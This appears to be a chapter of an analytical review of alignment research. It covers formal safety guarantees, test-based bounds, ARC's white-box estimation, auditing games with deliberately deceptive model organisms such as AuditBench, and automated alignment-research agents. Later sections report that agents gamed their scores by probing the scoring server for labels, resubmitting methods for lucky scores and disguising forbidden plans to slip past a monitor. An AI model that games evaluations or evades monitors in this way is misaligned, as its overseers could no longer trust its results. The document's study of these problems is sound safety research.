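All three plans concern an algorithm that somebody has chosen. Kosoy objected to a theory that predicts arbitrary agents because Rice's theorem rules out a general check on what programs do.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a certain file. For any program P that never touches the file, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

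The theorem does not rule out guarantees about particular programs, and engineers do prove properties of software they have written with a proof in mind. It also does not strictly apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes, so in principle somebody could check the network by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100. Kosoy's conclusion therefore still holds in practice, and a theorist has to constrain how the system is built.

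### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that every system come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

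For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model could be a set of equations for the patient's blood sugar, and the specification could require the chance of a dangerously low level in any year to be below one in a million. The verifier would prove that the controller meets this specification.

The main objection is that the proof covers the equations and not the patient. If she catches an infection that the equations leave out, she may come to harm even though the proof is still valid. The same is true of a calculation about a bridge, but engineers have been testing their equations for bridges for a very long time. Nobody has equations for how people, companies and governments will respond to a general-purpose AI system.

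Defenders of the proposal replied that the world model does not have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth, so that the proof holds even in the worst of them. The system can also compare events with the model's predictions as it runs, and hand control to a simple backup when they diverge. This reply is good for an insulin pump but weaker for a system that acts on a whole society, because a range wide enough to include the truth may be too wide to prove anything useful, and the system may detect the divergence only after the harm has happened.

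The specification is also hard to write. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the physicist imagines an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. One could instead list what the system must not do, but he expects a clever system to find loopholes if it obeys only the letter of the list. If it obeys the spirit, a long list is no better than "Don't do bad things". A commenter replied that robust methods could still make systems highly reliable at much narrower tasks, and that this would be worthwhile.

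Work that followed the proposal mostly started with narrower tasks. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple designed, with applications such as balancing an electricity grid. Little has changed for general-purpose systems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) say in *Alignment via Generalization* that alignment is difficult partly because the field still lacks a general theory that yields useful guarantees.

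### What 3,000 clean tests establish

A developer can also get a guarantee from tests alone. Suppose she runs 3,000 independent tests, which she draws at random from the conditions in which people will use her system, and it passes them all. If the system fails in a fraction p of uses, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.001,

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an engineer tests a system 3,000 times without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a system that fails more often than that would pass all the tests less than about 5% of the time. In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n.

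This guarantee needs no theory of how the system works. But if people use the system a billion times, a failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, she would need about three billion independent tests. If she writes 30 questions and rephrases each of them 100 times, she learns much less than she would from 3,000 independent tests.

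The bound applies only to conditions like those tested. The physicist compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% reliable, or worse, at high speed in cold rain. More laps of the track would not reveal this problem. Predicting how the car will perform in the rain requires understanding how tyres interact with water.

### Aligned-PAC learning

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to make independent tests more useful by applying them to requirements as well as examples. They start from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs. Under a PAC guarantee, a model that does well on enough random examples will probably do about as well on new examples from the same source, by the same measure of error. The guarantee does not cover whether that measure is the right one.

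Their main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. Suppose that model A predicts routine driving slightly better than model B but responds much worse to hazards. With invented figures, A's error might be 0.001 lower in routine moments and 10 higher in hazards, which make up one moment in 100,000. A's average error is then lower by about 0.001 − 0.0001, or 0.0009, so A gets the better score even though it is far more dangerous.

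Aligned-PAC learning replaces the single measure with a whole population of requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ), where ℓ is a way of measuring loss (how badly the model does), D is a distribution of situations and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. A further probability distribution, T, covers the requirements themselves. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

P_(ℓ,D,τ)∼T [ E_x∼D ℓ(h, x) > τ ],

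the probability that h fails a requirement drawn at random from T. A model gains nothing by satisfying a requirement more comfortably than it has to, so better imitation on empty roads can't make up for collisions. Hazards can also have a requirement of their own, with as much weight as the developers choose, however rare they are on the road.

Developers train the model on some of the requirements and hold out others. Alignment then becomes a question of generalisation, of whether a model that satisfies the requirements it was trained on also satisfies the held-out ones.

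To measure the difference, let r_t(h) be the model's average loss on requirement t, and let

R(h; Q) = E_t∼Q [ max(r_t(h) − τ_t, 0)² ]

be its average squared violation when requirements come from Q. The "mis-alignment gap" is G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr), where T_tr picks one of the training requirements at random. A large positive gap means that success in training was misleading. A small gap alone proves little, because a model that fails every requirement equally badly has no gap at all.

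Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much evaluation is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the simplest method, the evaluator draws N new requirements and N training requirements and tests the model on k examples of each. It is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. For ε = 0.01, it means about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. Even an accuracy of 0.1 is coarse here, because the violations are squared. A model that exceeds every threshold by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a risk of only 0.09.

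A more elaborate method combines many rough assessments with a few careful ones. The number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the constant matters in practice. With the figures in their proof, this method needs about 4 million examples for ε = 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

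An evaluator who only wants a certificate can get one for less. She draws n requirements, tests the model on k examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose the model really violates more than a fraction ε of the requirements by more than a margin γ. The chance that she accepts it is then at most

exp[ −nε(1 − e^(−2kγ²)) ].

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a bad model, testing 600 requirements with 35 examples each is enough, or 21,000 examples in total. The rule about 3,000 clean tests is the special case where one example is always enough to reveal a violation. A bad model's chance of passing all n tests is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

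These theorems hold for networks of any size or design, so they are unusually easy to apply to modern systems. They assume that the model is fixed before the evaluation starts, that the evaluator draws requirements independently from T, that she uses fresh examples, and that all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. If a developer uses the results to improve the model, she needs new requirements for the next evaluation. A certificate also doesn't show which requirements the model violates. The 1% in the example could include the requirement to refuse to help somebody make a weapon. And since each requirement limits only an average, a model can satisfy it while doing terribly on a few examples.

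Another theorem covers a procedure that trains models one after another, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of the models at random for each use. The combination satisfies every training requirement with high probability if some possible model satisfies them all by a margin and the developers have a training method that gets close to the best result for any weighting. With 1,000 requirements, a guaranteed improvement of 0.1 in each round and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 32,000 models. The theorem shows that the aim is consistent, but training that many frontier models is impractical.

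Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave two large questions open, along with a narrower one about how to build the training method that their last theorem assumes. One of the large questions is how many requirements a model must meet in training before it will satisfy others. This question does not arise in the theorems about evaluation, which concern testing a finished model. A standard formula gives an answer when there are finitely many possible models, but it is useless for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights would need over 500 billion training requirements for an accuracy of 0.1. Real networks generalise from far less, and the available theories do not explain why, even for ordinary learning.

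The other question is how to choose T so that it represents what people want. Every guarantee is relative to T, just as every proof in guaranteed safe AI is relative to a world model. A thousand requirements that nearly duplicate each other may leave out something important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they note that it may have the same blind spots as the model it is testing. This question seems harder than the first, which a theorem could settle.

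### Matching random sampling

Tests reveal a failure only if it occurs during testing, and some failures may be too rare or too well hidden to turn up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it will fail. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out a criterion for success called the matching sampling principle. For the same amount of computing, an estimate based on the network's structure should be at least as accurate as one based on running the network on random inputs.

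Knowing a network's structure can help an evaluator estimate risks too rare to find by random testing. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. An evaluator who runs the network at random would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it. If she knows the conditions are independent, she can measure each one separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸.

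To state the criterion, let M_θ(x) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. It could be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of ε² Var[M_θ(x)]. ARC conjectures that for every network design there is an estimator G which takes no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

( G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)] )² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].

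Here π is an explanation of the network's structure, written in a formal language and at most about as long as the list of weights. Humans do not need to be able to understand it.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, which acts as a randomly chosen question. It requires G to be accurate on average over all the questions, because a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

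ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it has not managed to define formally. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Suppose the estimator starts with a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Anyone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ until it can explain why the other inputs should give 1 as well. This requirement makes sense for a model that training has selected to look good whenever somebody checks, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program.

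ARC asks only that a method match sampling, because some features of a network are effectively random and nobody can predict them without trying them. It expects that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure. This is a hope that the theorems so far do not cover.

### Results for random networks

In 2025 ARC reported that it could match sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random direction falls on the right side of each of a set of random planes. It had not yet published the details. ARC has since described these methods as fairly general for averages of random products.

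The main result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights on random inputs, more efficiently than sampling does. An MLP is a simple kind of neural network that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, then applies a fixed function to every resulting number.

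The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out, layer by layer, an approximate distribution for the network's activations, without running any input through the network. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. If the method keeps terms up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

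For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a large width, a small enough ε and polynomial functions between the layers. In experiments on networks 256 wide, with a common function that is not a polynomial, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

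The result on rare events is the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that each output was 1 if a certain number exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it would be 1. With the same amount of computation, an evaluator could have drawn 5,695 samples. When the true probability was about 1 in 570,000, those samples would usually have contained no 1s, while the new method's estimate was typically off by less than 30%. The new method outperformed every other method they tried until the probability fell to almost 1 in 57 million.

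These random networks do nothing useful, and nobody has trained them to look safe. The theorem also limits only the average error over all random choices of weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for every network. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a very small network to copy another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because its guarantees are good only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

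ARC said in 2026 that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and started a public contest to improve them. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, allows any method, including sampling, and offers $100,000 in prizes. ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid sampling, but one entrant in an earlier round, which used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that choosing samples more cleverly worked better. For instance, the entrant said that adjusting the inputs until their covariances were exactly right roughly halved the error. This is one contestant's own account. The final round is still open, and uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, with entries accepted until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

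### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's criterion is much clearer than "understand the network", because anyone can check whether an estimate beats sampling. But it will help engineers only if somebody can meet it for trained networks, and there is a theoretical obstacle to doing so. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would reveal no more than running the network.

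ARC plans to get around this by recording each piece of structure as it appears in the weights during training. It hopes that the time needed to build the explanation will be proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, the cost of producing a model would double, which ARC calls a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

The plan has large gaps. A researcher at ARC, speaking for himself in 2026, says the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. He thinks continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, which he calls the most neglected part of the work. Like guaranteed safe AI, ARC's approach still faces the difficulty of writing a specification.

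Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework, so the researcher would let engineers learn that by sampling. His reason is that training may have shaped the model to fool the people who check it, while nothing has shaped the world that way. Engineers could then use ordinary statistics for the world and save the stricter analysis for the model. This works less well when people choose inputs to make the model fail, because part of the world is then shaped to cause trouble too.

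## Measuring research progress on problems with a known answer

Nobody can yet prove much about a trained network, so developers mostly choose between techniques by trying them. But if a developer tries a technique meant to find hidden flaws on her new model and finds nothing, either the model is sound or the technique missed something. To learn which is more likely, she can try the technique on a model with a flaw she already knows about.

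In alignment research, a model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test methods of finding or fixing flaws. The term comes from biology, where people study fruit flies and mice partly to learn about other animals.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed such a game for language models in *Automating Auditing*. In 2025 Anthropic ran one with four teams. It had trained a model to do whatever reward models (the programs that stand in for human raters during RLHF) would rate highly, and not to admit this. Three of the four teams found this objective.

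Games with human auditors are expensive, and each team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025 by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, describes three AI agents that carry out audits. An AI auditor can start again with no memory of the last game, so experimenters can repeat the same audit with and without a tool and compare the results.

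Researchers can also use known answers to test how a company audits models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Anthropic, using three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the test was small. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. One that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless models would have about a 5% chance of flagging neither of the two. Also, nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

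### Marks's progress metric

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks of Anthropic (2025) proposed using auditing games to measure progress in auditing research. He was struck by how clearly researchers in some other areas of machine learning can state their goals. People who design new kinds of network try to make a model predict text better for a given amount of computing, and people who work on efficiency try to make it run faster. Prediction quality and speed are progress metrics, which are measures whose improvement a field treats as a sign of progress.

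Alignment researchers have no such number. Marks thinks this makes it hard for newcomers to know what to work on and for anyone to tell which research is succeeding, so the field defers to a few leading figures, who may be wrong and who disagree with each other. He suggests that auditing researchers build tools that raise an AI auditor's success rate on a standard set of model organisms. If the auditor finds the flaw in a fraction p₀ of games without a tool and p₁ with it, the tool's contribution is p₁ − p₀.

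For example, some researchers look for ways to describe how two versions of a model differ, and usually judge a method by whether its output seems to match real differences. Marks suggests they instead give the method to an auditor as a tool. They could then count how often the auditor discovers, say, that a model trained to write insecure code has also become misaligned in other ways.

Marks claimed only that this number has the right "shape" to be a progress metric. When he wrote, he knew of just one high-quality model organism for open-ended audits, the one from Anthropic's game with four teams. It had taken 8 to 12 person-months to make, although he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3. One weakness was that its training data included documents that more or less stated what was wrong with it, so an auditor who found one would understand most of the problem at once.

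He also worried about experimenters who know the answer. Most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and confirming it is easier. Someone who knows that a model sabotages its successors may unintentionally write instructions that lead the auditor to look for sabotage. This bias is hard to avoid when researchers have only one model organism, because they have to develop their auditor on the same model they test it on.

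### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, supplied many more model organisms in *AuditBench* (2026). They chose 14 behaviours to plant in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, a model might favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

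They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method on half and a more effective one on the other half. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession.

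The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each audit it investigated one model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, which were ordinary chat alone and ordinary chat with one of 12 tools. They ran the auditor 16 times on each of the 56 models in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

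With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has the model continue plain text instead of answering in a conversation, using varied openings written by a second AI model. The worst tool, honesty steering, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, even though it seems well suited to auditing. It changes the network's internal activity in a direction that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones.

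These averages depend heavily on how the experimenters made the models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger, so it would have averaged about 85% on a benchmark made only of such models. Its average on models that had learned from conversations works out at about 31%, since the benchmark has equal numbers of each kind. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion suits models trained on documents, so much of the tool's success may come from traces of the training method, which a naturally arising flaw might not leave.

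The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Each configuration was tested in 224 audits of these models, so chance alone would often produce a difference of 4 points, even if every audit were independent. The benchmark therefore gives no good evidence that any tool helped with the models that most resemble a competent liar.

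Other features of the scoring make the success rate hard to apply to a real audit. The auditor is not penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas a developer with ten suspicions would have to find out which to act on. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the score does not measure how often the auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. The average also gives flattery as much weight as secret political loyalty, so someone who feared only secret loyalty would want a different average.

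### Why good tools did not help the auditor

Several tools produced accurate clues when tested separately but did not raise the auditor's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they looked through the audits to see what had gone wrong.

The auditor often hardly used the tool. When it had to write its own openings for text completion, it never used the tool in two thirds of audits. With a tool that forces the model to begin its answer with certain words, the auditor tended to choose words that the model would probably have used anyway. The auditor had been too passive to benefit from these kinds of tool, which became the best three in the study when a second AI model wrote the inputs.

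Other tools distracted the auditors. One provided summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had already held with the model. Auditors with these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as auditors with ordinary chat, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They were better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone) but worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37 compared with 60). Honesty steering also misled auditors, because it often made models admit to misbehaviour they had not committed, and the auditors followed these false leads.

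Sometimes the auditor had good evidence but did not see what it meant. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing answers that fit only the tests. A tool for inspecting the model's internal activity correctly picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor attributed it to flattery.

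A tool made a large difference when it led the auditor to a question it would not have thought of. With ordinary chat, the auditor rarely discovered that one model praised Anthropic's researchers. One of the improved tools had this model write what a user might say next, and some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

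A tool may score badly on Marks's metric because of the tool itself or because of the auditor, and a better auditor might reverse the ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable. The score therefore measures how well a tool suits a particular user, which is close to what Parker meant by adequacy for a purpose. It is a fair test for someone who plans to give the tool to Claude Haiku 4.5, but weaker evidence of how much the tool reveals.

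### Performance gap recovered

While auditing games test whether people can find a flaw, another kind of known-answer problem tests whether they can train a model that knows more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger one in place of a future AI system that no human can reliably check.

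They first trained the weak model on correct answers and measured its performance, W. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained the strong model on those labels and measured its performance, S. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find the ceiling, C. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 81%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7. A strong model that copied all the weak model's mistakes would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as the model trained on correct answers would have a PGR of 1.

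Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperforms the weaker model. They measured how much of the gap it closed between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of this gap when trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. When they also trained it to be confident in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80%. None of their methods worked consistently across all settings, and results were much worse for predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

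The formula includes C, which experimenters can measure only when they have the correct answers. Nobody can calculate the PGR for a question beyond human judgement, so researchers have to argue that a method will work on such questions because it worked on easier ones. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons for caution. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so it may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, which may have made its knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

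The PGR can also change a lot with small measurement errors when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small, because it divides by that gap. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 64%, an error of one point in measuring S changes the PGR by 0.25. A high PGR also does not mean that the model makes few mistakes. In the first example, a model with a PGR of 0.97 would still be wrong about 11% of the time.

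### AI agents that raise the score

Once researchers have a number, they can have AI systems try to improve it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try this. Both the strong and weak models were small and openly available. The strong one had about 4 billion adjustable weights and the weak one about 0.5 billion, and their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

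Each agent could propose an idea, write the code, train a model, send its predictions to a server for scoring and read what the others had found. One simple method, which scored 0.68, first trains the strong model on the half of the examples its supervisor is most confident about, then trains it more slowly on all of them. The strong model learns the reliable pattern before it is trained on most of the supervisor's mistakes.

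The agents' methods had mixed results on other tasks and models. According to Anthropic's summary of the same experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial shows little about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that they applied the tested method poorly, and also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

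The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but they had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions helped only when they cut them to about ten over hundreds of hours.

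Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score and that most alignment problems are much messier. It expects the hard part of such research to shift from generating ideas to designing evaluations that the agents cannot game. This seems right, and it means that people will need to understand what they want to measure at least as well as before, which an agent that raises the PGR does not help them do.

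### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the same approach to ten faults that matter more directly, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to do better on three to five public benchmarks. The agents had up to 48 hours and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

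The score resembles the PGR. For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculate

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of the original model and the optimum is a perfect score. They combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Suppose that a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. The ordinary average is about 40%, but the geometric mean is only about 15%. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on some tests and neglecting another.

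Chen and colleagues took more precautions than Wen and colleagues had. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate AI monitor read their code before they could run it, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each fault secret from the agents. The agents' top method did better than the original model on all ten secret benchmarks. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly every case, to conversations in which Petri tried to provoke the fault. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

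These are better reasons for confidence than high scores on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. But the agents reduced the faults without removing them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get that far. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The agents could see a score, change their method and try again, while the researchers submitted each idea once and never learned how it did. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

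The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good, and each score varied randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues read their result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try out many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

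A monitor later found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from an attempt they had caught cheating, but they add that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

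In an early trial on a much larger system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the model's score on Petri's tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising for that same score, so this trial lacks the independent check that makes the results on small models persuasive.

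Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also do not cover the research that is hardest to check, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Whether a number should guide the field

Richard Ngo objected strongly to Marks's proposal, calling "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. He argued that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score on a scale designed for the old ones. He thought that alignment is a problem because machine learning has pursued higher scores instead of deep explanations, so alignment researchers who copy its methods are abandoning what they ought to contribute. He also thought bad metrics were worse than none because they mislead people.

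Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a far larger explosion per gram of material than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was defending one particular metric rather than metrics in general, and he wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with it.

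Ngo answered that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. He said scientists should keep a list of unsolved problems, but that predicting which of them a theory like Darwin's would settle is about as hard as inventing the theory. He thought that if physicists had chosen a metric to improve after Galileo, they would have lost most of the progress that followed. He wanted new researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and he considered it healthy for them to be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing.

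Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions. The size of that error was an excellent test of general relativity once Einstein had the theory, but it was a poor guide to finding it. Astronomers who tried to remove the error directly proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Similarly, researchers might confirm a theory of how training gives a model its goals by using it to predict which tools will expose which model organisms, but they would be unlikely to discover such a theory if they only tried to raise the tools' success rate.

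The automated experiments partly support this view. They suggest that a search for higher scores can find useful methods without finding new concepts. For each fault, Chen's agents mostly settled on one kind of method, usually the one that dominates existing research. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. When another AI model accepted only novel proposals, the resulting method did much better in Petri's conversations on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

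But Marks's metric is for judging tools, and a developer who has to audit a model next month needs the best tool available, whether or not anyone has explained why it works. In the discussion under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, one commenter argued that alignment aims to build systems with certain properties, which is engineering, and that engineering can advance before the science does. The commenter added that when results are hard to check, people without a shared measure end up depending on a few experts' judgement. Ngo had already said that he was happy for some people to do engineering, but that they would not get far without a firm scientific foundation. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Ngo's argument is a good reason not to judge the whole field by an auditor's success rate, but it does not show that the rate is a bad measure of auditing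 tools.

### Whether the test models resemble the dangerous ones

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found the proposal reasonable but made the kind of specific criticism Marks had asked for. He worried that the test models would be too unlike the misaligned systems that concern him most. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can learn a lot by provoking them and watching what they do. He does not expect this to work on the most worrying systems. Some very capable systems might also be bad at keeping secrets, but they would be easier to audit, so auditing research would matter less.

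AuditBench makes this worry more serious. Its best tools all work by getting the model to produce revealing text, and they lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit. Tools for inspecting a network's internal activity did not compensate for this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest kind of model, but lowered it by about 4 points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. If dangerous systems resemble the hardest models in the benchmark, a large rise in the overall average could come entirely from cases that do not matter.

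Greenblatt also suspected that the metric would favour tools that make up for an AI auditor's weaknesses. A tool that saves effort might greatly improve the results of an auditor that gives up easily, whereas a human without the tool could work harder. The auditor in AuditBench seems to have such weaknesses, since it ignored a useful tool in two thirds of its audits.

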